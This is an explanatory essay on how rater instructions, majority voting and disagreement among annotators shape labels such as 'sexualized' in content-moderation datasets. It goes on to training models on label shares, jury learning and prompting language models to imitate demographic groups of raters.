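One possible reason is that the normative raters knew the setting. A skirt may look short for an office but ordinary for a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore ran a third condition, in which raters answered the factual questions after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from the normative ones under all four codes. Mentioning the setting made a significant difference to the factual answers about clothing and comments, but not to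 those about meals and dogs, so knowing the occasion seems to affect what people count as revealing.

Accumulated mistakes could also explain part of the gap. A rater who wrongly answers yes 5% of the time on each of three questions will flag about 14% of harmless outfits, because one wrong yes is enough. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who knew the rule gave fewer yes answers on 11 of the 12 features in the four codes. In a smaller check, people who knew the rule also gave similar verdicts whether they assessed the features before or after deciding.

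The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a rule is at stake. Wrongly reporting a violation could get someone into trouble, unlike wrongly calling a skirt short. They didn't test this. If they are right, the direction of the gap should depend on which mistake raters fear more. The British police rater who leaned toward flagging borderline images, for fear of letting down a victim, might well be stricter when she knows the rule than when she is only describing a picture. The raters in this experiment were online workers with no stake in the codes. According to Zewe's MIT News article, *Study: AI Models Fail to Reproduce Human Judgements about Rule Violations*, the team hoped to repeat the experiment with experts such as doctors or lawyers.

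The dress code experiment is only a partial guide to "sexualized". Balagopalan and colleagues left out "sexually provocative" because they wanted features that a model could plausibly learn to detect and that didn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The gap appeared even for features as plain as a short skirt. The experiment doesn't show whether it would be wider for a word that already sounds like an accusation.

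### What happens to a model trained on factual labels

The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the normative raters' verdicts as the correct answers. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people saw none. Switching to factual labels hurt performance about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, switching the smaller model from factual to normative labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while moving to a larger model and keeping the factual labels raised accuracy by only about 2.

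A model should do better on a test when its training labels came from the same question as the test answers, so the useful finding is how much worse it does when they didn't. The experiment can't show that the normative verdicts were right. A school that bans short skirts could object that the lenient raters had rewritten its rule, and that the raters who only judged whether a skirt was short had applied it properly. Balagopalan and colleagues call it an open question whether the correct method is to settle the facts and then apply the rule, or to reach a judgment and then justify it. But if the aim is to reproduce what people decide when they enforce a rule, factual labels will make the model too strict, at least for codes like these.

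It is hard to know how many real systems have this problem, because companies seldom publish the questions they ask raters. The researchers suspect that reusing cheap factual labels for normative judgments is standard practice, but they could name only a few likely examples, including systems that check clothing on construction sites and systems that monitor online exams.

A developer building a filter for sexualized images could take an existing collection with labels such as "bikini" and "cleavage" and write a rule that blocks some combination of them. Even if all the labels were accurate, the filter could block swimwear ads that the raters who labeled the images would have allowed.

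### Collecting opinions or enforcing one rule

People judging the same concept can still answer differently depending on whether the instructions ask for their own opinions or tell them to apply someone else's definition. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

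| Question and instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines increased agreement, but the more official-sounding question alone did not. People who had only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions, and they tended to split over the same tweets, so they were probably still giving their own opinions.

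We can infer from these scores that people gave the rarer of the two answers about a fifth of the time in the groups without detailed guidelines and about a sixth of the time in the group that had them. So the guidelines hardly changed the overall proportions, but they got people to give the same answers to the same tweets. In the dress-code experiment, by contrast, the main finding was a change in how many violations people reported. A developer who checks only the agreement between raters would miss such a change, because the raters in one group can agree closely and still be stricter than those in another. High agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines are right about what is hateful.

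Röttger and colleagues argue that the makers of a dataset should choose one of the two approaches in advance, because their uses are incompatible. A dataset of opinions works like a survey and can show where people disagree. In a study of eight countries that Röttger and colleagues cite, views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in all of them considered support for mass murder very harmful. But a dataset of opinions needs dozens or even hundreds of suitable raters per item to represent a population, and it is hard to use for training a model to follow one policy.

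A platform that has to enforce its policy needs raters to apply written guidelines. Disagreement between raters is then a problem to fix, by correcting their errors or clarifying the guidelines. Written guidelines also give outsiders something definite to criticize. However, somebody has to decide whose view the guidelines reflect, and no set of guidelines covers every case, so raters still use their own judgment in the rest.

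Many datasets were built by giving raters a vague instruction and keeping the majority label from a few answers per item. Suppose three of five raters label a picture "sexualized" after reading a one-line definition. Five people are too few to be a fair sample of public opinion, and the definition gave them hardly any policy to apply. A model trained on such labels learns a mixture of the raters' own standards and their guesses about what the developer wanted.

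A dataset can include both kinds of question, as long as it keeps the answers separate. DIVE has ordinary people's opinions and policy raters' judgments about the same images, and users can tell them apart. A dataset could likewise record a factual answer and a normative one for each image, preferably from different people so that one answer doesn't influence the other. This would cost more, but it would let a developer directly measure how much the two answers differ for "sexualized".

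Policy raters could also record which rule they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this because prescriptive datasets usually keep the label but not its connection to the guidelines. The developer could then see when raters had agreed on a result for different reasons, as the justices did in the *Redrup* cases.

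## When a single label helps and when it hides error

Most dataset makers combine several ratings of an item into one label. This does little harm and often helps when the item has a right answer that a few raters missed. It does more harm when people hold different views about the item, because the label then depends partly on which raters were chosen.

### What a majority can fix

Suppose five raters check a picture for nudity. The picture contains none, but each rater independently has a 10% chance of slipping and answering "yes" anyway. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them slip on the same picture:

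10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

So five rather careless people produce a wrong label less than 1% of the time. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a similar result with real raters. Three native speakers judged whether each of several thousand Arabic YouTube comments was sexist, without being told that 450 of the comments were tests whose answer followed clearly from the guidelines. Individual raters got 98.3% of these right on average, and the majority got all 450 right. If raters at that accuracy made mistakes independently, we would expect fewer than one wrong majority among the 450 comments.

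Suppose 60% of people would call a picture sexualized. The majority of a five-person panel would call it sexualized about 68% of the time, so two such panels would disagree about 43% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). Two people chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time, so using ten raters instead of two reduces disagreement by only about five percentage points.

| Raters per panel | Majority wrong, if each rater slips 10% of the time | Majority says yes, if 60% of people would | Two panels contradict each other on the 60–40 picture |
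|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 65% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 68% | 43% |
| 101 | Practically never | 98% | 4% |

A panel of 101 raters would give a repeatable answer, but 40% of people would still disagree with it, and few developers will pay for that many ratings of each picture.

The second column also depends on the raters slipping independently. Suppose all the slips fall on one-fifth of the pictures, perhaps the dark or badly cropped ones, and each rater gets half of those wrong. The average rater still slips 10% of the time, but the majority is now also wrong on 10% of all pictures, so five raters do no better than one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found signs of such clustering in a language task, where the odds that a rater departed from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. However, the researchers identified the ambiguous items partly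 from the raters' own answers, so the link is partly circular.

Training can exaggerate a small majority further. Suppose a developer collects five ratings for each of 1,000 similar pictures and labels each picture by majority vote. If 60% of people would call each one sexualized, about 683 get the label "sexualized" and 317 don't. A well-trained model would give all of them a score near 0.68, so a cutoff at one-half would flag every one. The filter would treat similar pictures more consistently than the majority votes did, but it would overrule the same 40% of people every time.

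### What this does to a test score

Suppose that people split 95 to 5 on 80% of the items in a test and 60 to 40 on the other 20%, and that the label always records the larger side. A model that matches every label scores 100%. But the chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen person is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

No model that gives one answer per item could average more than 88% agreement here. Within that average, the model agrees with 95% of people on the easy items but only 60% on the hard ones.

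Labels from real panels are worse than this, because a panel of five sometimes picks the label that fewer people support. If a second panel of five relabeled the whole test, a model that had matched all of the first panel's labels would drop from 100% to about 91% with the same answers.

Differences between test scores can come from the labels. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model's agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.46 for Italian videos, 0.36 for Swedish and 0.29 for French. The human raters had also agreed least about the French videos, and in each language the model reached between 69% and 74% of the limit that the researchers derived from the raters' agreement. The researchers reasonably attribute the differences more to the labels than to the model, though three languages are too few to prove this.

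### How dataset makers settle disagreements

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 public datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. Company datasets may differ, and the survey doesn't cover sexual images.

| What the makers did when raters disagreed | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Took the majority's answer | 48 |
| Brought in additional raters | 27 |
| Used another rule, such as a different threshold | 12 |
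| Discarded the item | 9 |
| Held a meeting | 8 |
| Didn't report what they did | 31 |
| Not applicable | 16 |

The counts add up to more than 135 because some makers used more than one method.

A common way to add raters is to ask a third person only when the first two disagree. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a set of hate-speech datasets labeled this way. The method gives the same labels as a three-person majority, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree, and it requires fewer ratings. But two raters will agree 52% of the time on an item that splits people 60–40, so about half of such items never reach a third rater, and the records show no disagreement about them.

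The HASOC raters also met online to discuss borderline posts, but often still couldn't agree. Meetings catch oversights, as they did for the experts who labeled films for objectification, and Wang, Caines and Hutchings think dataset makers should use meetings more. But raters can defer to a colleague, which may have happened when the Dutch police reviewers could see each other's votes. Unless someone writes down why a rater changed their answer, readers can't tell whether a unanimous result after a meeting came from an argument or from deference to a senior colleague.

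A threshold can require more or fewer votes than a majority before a label applies. With three raters, a picture that 20% of people would call sexualized gets that label 49% of the time if one vote is enough, 10% if it takes two, and less than 1% if it takes all three. A developer who sets the threshold has to decide whether it is worse to apply the label wrongly or to miss it. Databases of confirmed abuse images often require three votes, while a company that wants an image generator to avoid anything doubtful might act on one. Tonneau and colleagues defined their adult-content labels in all three ways and reran one of their comparisons with each to check whether the result depended on the threshold. This check is easy, but only if the dataset still contains the separate votes.

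Discarding disputed items raises scores because models get those items wrong most often. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained BERT, a small language model, on majority labels from HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that three raters each labeled hateful, offensive or normal. The model matched the majority label on 80% of the test posts where raters had been unanimous, but on only 58% of the others, which made up about half of the test. Its overall score was 69%, so dropping the disputed posts would raise it to 80% without any change to the model. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to its errors, averaging 71% when it was wrong about posts that had divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive".

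Discarding borderline pictures can be the right choice for some purposes. The psychologists who kept only the most and least sexual photographs in their collection needed clear examples for an experiment. But a content filter will have to classify pictures like the ones they discarded. If its makers removed such pictures from both the training data and the test, the filter has no borderline examples to learn from, and the test can't measure its errors on them.

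### Where models make their errors

The final dataset in Bazaid and Zubiaga's November 2026 study has 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, gathered from videos on topics such as marriage, work and women's dress. Two men and one woman from the relevant country judged each comment. All three agreed on 65.9% of the comments, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.53.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the comments for testing and trained two small Arabic language models on the rest. They also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and four larger models built for Arabic. These five received the raters' definition of sexism and some labeled examples, but no further training.

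The two trained models and GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30–45% of the contested comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones, depending on the model and dialect. Contested comments made up 31% of the test, so at the middle of those ranges they would account for about half of all errors. The gap between the two error rates was smaller for the four Arabic-centered models, at 7 to 13 percentage points across the whole test, and on Egyptian comments it was close to zero or reversed. These models called so many harmless comments sexist that their errors were spread across both contested and unanimous comments.

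Some of the concentration of errors in contested comments is inevitable, because the votes that make a comment contested also decide its label. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment sexist and three raters split 2–1. A fourth person would agree with the majority label only 52% of the time, or 68% if the population splits 80 to 20. A model that errs on 30–45% of such comments may therefore be doing as well as a new human rater would. Bazaid and Zubiaga similarly note that a contested label records which side had two votes, which a model can't be expected to predict.

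A fairer test uses some raters to find the disputed items and a different rater to supply the answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) does this with texts that three people classified. It uses two people's labels to sort the texts into clear and ambiguous, then compares the models' answers with the third person's. In the studies where raters were more reliable, 13 models agreed with that person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones, on average. So the gap remains even when the raters who sort the texts don't supply the answers. The models also disagreed with one another more on the ambiguous texts, and most were more likely to change their answers on these texts after a small change in the prompt. A developer checking whether a filter is consistent with itself should probably start with the items people disagreed about.

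Unreliable labels explain only some of the errors in the Arabic study, and a single score hid some of the others. GPT-5.6 Terra and the better of the two trained models scored similarly (0.80 and 0.77) on a standard measure that weights both classes equally, but they tended to make opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more than half of the comments that only one rater had called sexist. The trained models were more likely to miss sexism, and they missed 12–26% of the comments that all three raters had called sexist.

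One researcher read 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged as sexist and both trained models had classified correctly. The largest group, 35 comments, gave women religious or modesty advice, such as a reminder that the hijab is an obligation. All three raters had called 23 of those 35 "not sexist", so disagreement among these raters can't explain why the model flagged those 23. Raters from another country might have judged them differently. But a platform that moderates Egyptian comments by Egyptian standards would want to know about this pattern, and the overall score doesn't show it.

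*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) proposes scoring models separately where people agree and where they don't. The study used human answers to five yes-or-no questions about each of 300 German TikTok posts that the platform had removed. Two questions had a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667 and went into the agreement group: whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony or its 2024 election (0.74). The other three went into the disagreement group: whether a post was meant mainly to entertain (0.55), whether it was intolerant (0.48) and whether it encouraged reflection (0.38).

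The researchers ran six models from two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, five times on each post. For the agreement group, they compared the models' most common answers with majority labels. For the disagreement group, they used measures such as the Brier score, which here is the average squared gap between the share of a model's runs that returned yes and the share of people who answered yes, so lower scores are better.

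They conclude that larger models tend to do best where people agree, but often do worse than medium-sized ones where people disagree. The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from the question about intolerance, where the medium-sized models scored 0.17 and 0.12 and the largest ones 0.31 and 0.20 (lower is better). On the other two disputed questions, the largest Qwen model did best of the six. All six models scored 0.26 or higher on the question about entertainment, which is worse than a model that always answered "50%", since that model would score 0.25 at worst.

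This protocol can't show whether errors are concentrated in posts that raters disagreed on, because it classifies whole questions, rather than individual posts, as disputed or undisputed. A post that everyone called intolerant still counts as disputed because people disagreed about intolerance in general. The two groups are also scored with different measures, so their scores can't be compared. Classifying individual posts and using the same measure for both groups would fix both problems.

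Neither the Arabic study nor the German one is about sexual images. They suggest what to look for when testing a filter for sexualized pictures, but the filter's error rates could be quite different from those in the studies.

### When one label is the right choice

A moderator has to either leave a picture up or take it down, even when raters disagree about it. Someone who posts a swimwear photograph can also fairly expect the same treatment as someone who posted a similar one yesterday. If a platform sent each picture to one random rater, a picture that 60% of raters think breaks the rules would come down 60% of the time, depending on who reviewed it. A fixed label, even a debatable one, at least lets users learn what the platform permits.

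A single label also suits a dataset whose raters apply a written policy instead of giving their own opinions, as Wang, Caines and Hutchings accept. But a majority vote may not be the best way to choose it. Three hurried raters can outvote the one who read the guidelines, and a vote with no recorded reason has the same weakness as the *Redrup* reversals. A decision by whoever is responsible for the policy, with a sentence of explanation, would be more useful to the next rater.

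A platform can act on a single label and still keep the individual votes, for example to give cases where raters split 3–2 priority on appeal. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects difficult cases, subjectivity or several plausible answers, and argued that this information is too useful to discard. Developers can also train and test models on all the ratings.

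The votes are also hard to reconstruct later. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether their models could tell contested comments from unanimous ones. When given one of each, the best model rated the contested comment as less certain in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that keeps only the majority label can't count on its model to find the disputed cases later.

### Telling carelessness from conviction

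To decide whether a dissenting vote is worth keeping, a developer needs to know why the rater cast it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* treats each answer as the product of several things:

answer = f(shared reading + personal reading, difficulty of the item, rater's habits, momentary slip)

If one rater calls a swimwear photograph sexualized and four others don't, that single vote isn't enough to tell why the rater disagreed. A second vote from the same rater and a written reason can help distinguish between some of the possible explanations.

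| Rater's answer two weeks later | Reason | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not sexualized | "I clicked the wrong button" | A slip |
| Not sexualized | "It depends who it's for" | The picture is ambiguous |
| Sexualized | "The rules ban all swimwear", when they don't | A lasting misunderstanding |
| Sexualized | "The pose is there for the viewer" | A considered view |

Repetition alone would miss the third case, a rater who has misread the instructions, because that rater can be just as consistent as someone with a firm opinion. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that raters in two language datasets differed in recognizable ways, both in the labels they favored and in how they explained them. Carelessness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, but a stable habit doesn't necessarily reflect a considered view.

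In the Arabic study, raters changed their answer on 6.6% of the comments they saw again. Two different raters disagreed on about 23% of comments, a figure calculated from the share of split votes. If two raters with identical views would disagree about as often as one rater disagrees with herself, raters' inconsistency with themselves explains roughly three-tenths of the disagreement. In *Consistency is Key*, the same calculation gave about four-fifths, but earlier raters had already disagreed about its texts. The Arabic figure is uncertain because each rater repeated only 32 comments.

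The raters' overall labeling rates support the same conclusion. One Moroccan rater called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%, although every rater in the study got at least 95% of the clear check items right. The two were evidently paying attention and probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. The check items can't confirm this because none of them was a borderline case.

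*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used written reasons to identify errors. Four raters judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a sentence to justify each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

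| | Different labels across the 500 items | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 878 | 0.35 |
| After raters reviewed their own | 749 | 0.50 |
| After colleagues reviewed them | 642 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 129 of the 878 original labels (about 15%) were errors, which is a lot for careful, paid raters. Yet after the raters reviewed their own labels and withdrew the ones they no longer believed, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so much of the disagreement persisted.

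The first review may overstate the errors. Raters saw their colleagues' reasons alongside their own, so some may have changed their minds because a good argument persuaded them, not because they had made a mistake. In the third row, a label and its reason passed only if at least two of the other three raters approved, which is again a majority vote. The rise to 0.69 therefore partly reflects the removal of minority views, whether or not they were mistaken.

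HateXplain's raters gave a simpler kind of reason by highlighting the words behind their choice. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive", and compared the highlights of pairs of raters who chose different labels. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words both raters marked by the number either marked. The overlap was at least half in 58% of these pairs, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who disagreed on the label (0.59) as for pairs who agreed (0.57).

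Two raters who highlight the same insult but label it differently probably didn't misread the post, although an insult is easy to spot and someone who only skimmed might highlight it too. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out carelessness with three raters per post. For pictures, raters could mark the part of the image that decided their label. Diesel and the ASA, for example, might both have marked the handbag.

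Reasons can also show that a disagreement isn't about the item. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, sorted a sample of its disagreements into categories, including one for answers that differed but were all correct and another for disagreements that merely followed from an earlier one. The DIVE raters who ticked "sexual" or "stereotype" for the same complaint about the secretary would fit the first category.

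The main drawback is the cost. Each of the four raters in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes of paid work per item in total. GPT-4 was the best automatic method in the study for finding likely errors, but it was still worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) explores having language models write the explanations. A cheaper plan is to ask for reasons and repeat ratings only where the first raters disagree. But three raters will all agree 28% of the time on an item that divides people 60–40, so a developer should also recheck some of the unanimous items.

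## Training and testing on the full spread of ratings

Suppose five raters judged a picture and three called it "sexualized". A developer who kept all five votes can train a model to predict the 3–2 split, or to predict how each rater would vote. The second kind of model also lets the developer choose a hypothetical panel of people and classify pictures by the panel's predicted vote.

### Training on the share of raters

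Training needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the target. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the target for answer *k*, and qₖ is the probability the model gives that answer. With a majority label, the target is 1 for "sexualized" and 0 for "not sexualized". With label shares, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. With these shares as targets, a model that is 95% sure the picture is sexualized has a loss of −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05), or 1.23.

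| Model's score for "sexualized" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

With the majority label, the loss is lowest when the model is as certain as possible. With the share of raters who said yes, the loss is lowest at exactly 0.60, and the near-certain score has the highest loss of the three. After training on the shares for many similar pictures, the model should settle near 0.60, so its score estimates the share of raters who would say yes. Majority labels from panels of five would push the score to about 0.68.

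Training on the full spread of ratings is easy, because treating every vote as a separate training example gives the same average loss. It also requires no information about the raters, but leaving that information out is its main weakness. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a developer making a decision usually needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do.

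### Predicting each rater

Their alternative works like a film recommendation service, which predicts what viewers will think of a new film from their past ratings and those of similar viewers. They used 107,620 social media comments, and five people rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. More than 17,000 people took part, each rating at least 20 comments. The model represents the comment, the rater and the rater's demographic groups as lists of numbers, and learns to predict a rating from them. It can then predict how any of those people would rate a new comment.

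| What the model uses | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
|---|---|
| The comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

Demographic groups account for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest comes from learning individual raters' habits. This is consistent with DIVE, where raters disagreed nearly as much within groups as across them.

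Predictions of individual raters' answers can also be combined to predict the spread of ratings. The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) has one task for predicting the spread of labels and another for predicting each rater's answer. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted language models to predict individual raters' answers and combined these predictions, with competitive results on the task of predicting the spread.

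### Choosing a panel

Gordon and colleagues call their method "jury learning". It has four steps:

1. The developer decides who should fill the seats on a panel, for example six women and six men.
2. The program randomly picks raters from the dataset who fit those seats, and predicts how each would rate the new item.
3. It averages the twelve predictions.
4. It repeats this with 100 different panels and uses the median result as the verdict.

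No real person sees the new item, and the imaginary jurors don't discuss it. The program can also report how many of the 100 panels reached the same verdict, and find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

The way a panel's seats are divided between groups can change its verdict if the groups differ enough. Suppose the model predicts that 40% of one group and 70% of another would call a picture sexualized. A 12-seat panel split evenly between them averages 55%, while one with nine seats for the first group averages 47.5%. With a cutoff of 50%, only the evenly split panel labels the picture sexualized, even though the predictions for each group are the same.

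The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 usable juries, non-White raters had 2.9 times the representation they had in the training data, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier. It isn't clear how many of these changes came from the composition of the juries. The standard classifier was a different and less accurate model, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the moderators had copied the makeup of the original raters. Still, as one would expect, raters disagreed more often on the comments whose verdict changed (46% of the time) than on the others (37%).

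### Two experts and twenty films

The closest test to "sexualized" is MObyGaze, the film dataset about objectification. Two experts from the research team watched 43 hours of film and marked 6,072 segments. They compared their work on two films and revised the definitions before they did the rest. Their agreement on the level of objectification was 0.74, which means that 74% of the differences between their records of the same film were smaller than expected from comparing records of different films. This measure is not a kappa score.

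Tores and colleagues used another measure of agreement for the individual features. Agreement was 0.74 for appearance, 0.62 for posture and 0.60 for body, but only 0.45 for clothing and 0.37 for expressions of emotion. The experts were supposed to mark clothing only if they thought it contributed to objectification, which is harder to judge than whether a skirt is short.

The researchers then compared five ways of training a small vision model to find segments with objectifying features. They tested each model against the experts' original annotations.

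| Training method | Accuracy | Share of positive segments found |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each expert | 62% | 58% |
| One model, all annotations pooled | 57% | 42% |
| One label, taking the higher of the two | 62% | 77% |
| Both labels, averaging the loss | 58% | 65% |
| Both labels, counting only the one closer to the model's answer | 62% | 72% |

Averaging the loss is the same as training on label shares of 0, 0.5 or 1. Here it did no better than training on a single label. Tores and colleagues conclude that the experts were consistent enough for a single label to work best.

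The evidence for that is thin. Accuracy varied by several points between groups of test films, so most of the differences in that column could be chance. The single-label model found more positive segments partly because its training labels counted a segment as positive if either expert did, which trained it to label more segments positive. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive segments found with the share of flagged segments that are correct, was 0.677, compared with about 0.676 for labeling every segment positive.

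The test also required a yes or no on every segment. When the experts disagree, either answer matches exactly one of them, so a model gets no credit for predicting the disagreement. A fairer test of label shares would use more than two raters and score the predicted spread of their ratings. Tores and colleagues say nobody should use MObyGaze for content filtering or censorship.

### Demographic experts and synthetic ratings

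Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tried to make better use of demographics in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. To predict each rating, it selects two or three experts based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics, then combines their predictions.

DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on the toxicity comments that Gordon and colleagues had used, and their version of jury learning did much worse. DEM-MoE also did well on offensive language. It was weaker on a set of chatbot conversations where demographics predicted little about the ratings and a fine-tuned Llama model did best. So the design seems to help when demographic groups rate differently.

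Some groups had too few raters to learn from, so the researchers asked four language models to give ratings as people with particular demographic profiles. They compared the models' errors with those of a method that always predicts the average rating.

| Task | Always predicting the average | Llama 3.3 70B, the best model overall |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Politeness | 0.85 | 0.93 |
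| Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Toxicity | 1.05 | 0.93 |

Llama had a lower error than always predicting the average rating on three of the five tasks. The other three models together did so once in 15 attempts. This comparison is slightly harsh, because always predicting the average gives a fairly low error without distinguishing rude comments from polite ones, and Llama's ratings did tend to rise and fall with people's. Still, Xu and colleagues' description, "moderately" aligned, seems generous for some of these tasks.

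Adding the synthetic ratings to the training data helped most on offensiveness and chatbot safety, but didn't help on doctors' communication. Randomly chosen profiles helped more than profiles selected to add different viewpoints. This suggests that the gain may have come from more training data rather than from representing missing groups.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Rastogi and colleagues tried the same idea on DIVE's images, using a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They gave it the human raters' instructions and told it to answer as a member of a group, such as East Asian women aged 44 and over. Its rank correlation with the matching group's ratings averaged 0.024 without demographic information and about 0.23 with it. Adding example ratings made almost no difference.

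The measure, Kendall's tau, compares how the model and the people order pairs of images. Leaving ties aside, 0.23 means they agree on the order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That agreement is still weak and probably doesn't show that Gemma had learned much about the groups. DIVE's groups gave similar ratings, so a model that rated like an average person should do about equally well for all of them. At 0.024, Gemma's ratings barely tracked anyone's, and the longer prompt may just have got it to attempt the task properly. One way to check would be to compare the ratings it gave as one group with another group's ratings.

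*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness in text. It compared the spread of ratings each model predicted with the actual spread in each demographic group. When given no demographic profile, the models matched White and college-educated raters best, so leaving demographics out doesn't make a model neutral.

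Adding a profile made little difference on average to models trained to follow instructions, because its effects went in opposite directions. On offensiveness, telling these models to answer as a Black person made their predictions less like Black raters' answers, seemingly because the models exaggerated the difference between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' average was 0.052 above the overall average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the overall average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Larger models didn't benefit more from profiles.

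On politeness, profiles often improved the match, but mainly because the models had been rating everything too low and the profiles raised most ratings. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the same direction as the real differences for the group described. A similar effect could explain Gemma's improvement on DIVE.

More detailed profiles don't reliably help either. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of demographic attributes on five smaller open models. Agreement with people usually peaked at one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them. On toxicity, the best combination raised one model's agreement (kappa) from 0.28 to 0.32. That probably overstates the benefit, because the best of the 255 possible combinations of eight attributes will score well partly by luck. On politeness, four of the five models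 did best with no demographic attributes in the prompt.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) tested models including two newer commercial ones, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, on predicting whether most raters from each of four broad cultural groups would call a text unsafe. The models did better than always answering "unsafe" on two datasets, but not consistently on the third, the only one with raters from all four groups. The study excluded DIVE because it contains images. Both commercial models are small, so the strongest current models might do better, but there seems to be no published test of how well those models imitate groups of raters on sexual images.

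### Someone still has to decide

However well a model predicts the spread, somebody has to choose a cutoff. What the spread adds is a way to choose it for a reason. Suppose a fraction *q* of people would call a picture sexualized. Blocking it causes harm *a* for each person who would have allowed it, and showing it causes harm *b* for each person who objects. Blocking does less harm when

*q* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

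A children's app might set *b* at three times *a* and block anything above 0.25. An art archive might set *a* at three times *b* and block only above 0.75. The app would block our picture, at 0.60, and the archive would show it, even though both could use the same model. The values of *a* and *b* are moral judgments that can't be derived from the ratings, but the developer at least has to state them.

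Choosing the panel gives a company more power, which it could misuse. It could leave out the people most affected, fill the seats with people who share its views, or blame an unpopular decision on the "jury". Gordon and colleagues acknowledge these risks and argue that the company remains responsible for the outcome. They want companies to publish the composition of their juries so that outsiders can challenge it. They also point out that ordinary training has an implicit jury, which was 74% White in their dataset. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't establish which panel is right.

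It also isn't obvious that panel seats should go to demographic groups. Saakyan and colleagues found that 123 of 887 DIVE images would probably be judged unsafe by only one cultural group. But they counted any rating above "not at all" harmful as unsafe, and some groups had as few as three raters for an image. Cultural background also didn't improve predictions of DIVE ratings once the researchers had accounted for age, gender and ethnicity. For "sexualized", it might make more sense to balance a panel between people who judged earlier pictures strictly and people who judged them leniently. The developer then wouldn't have to guess raters' opinions from their ethnicity, or store their sexual orientation or politics, which could leak.

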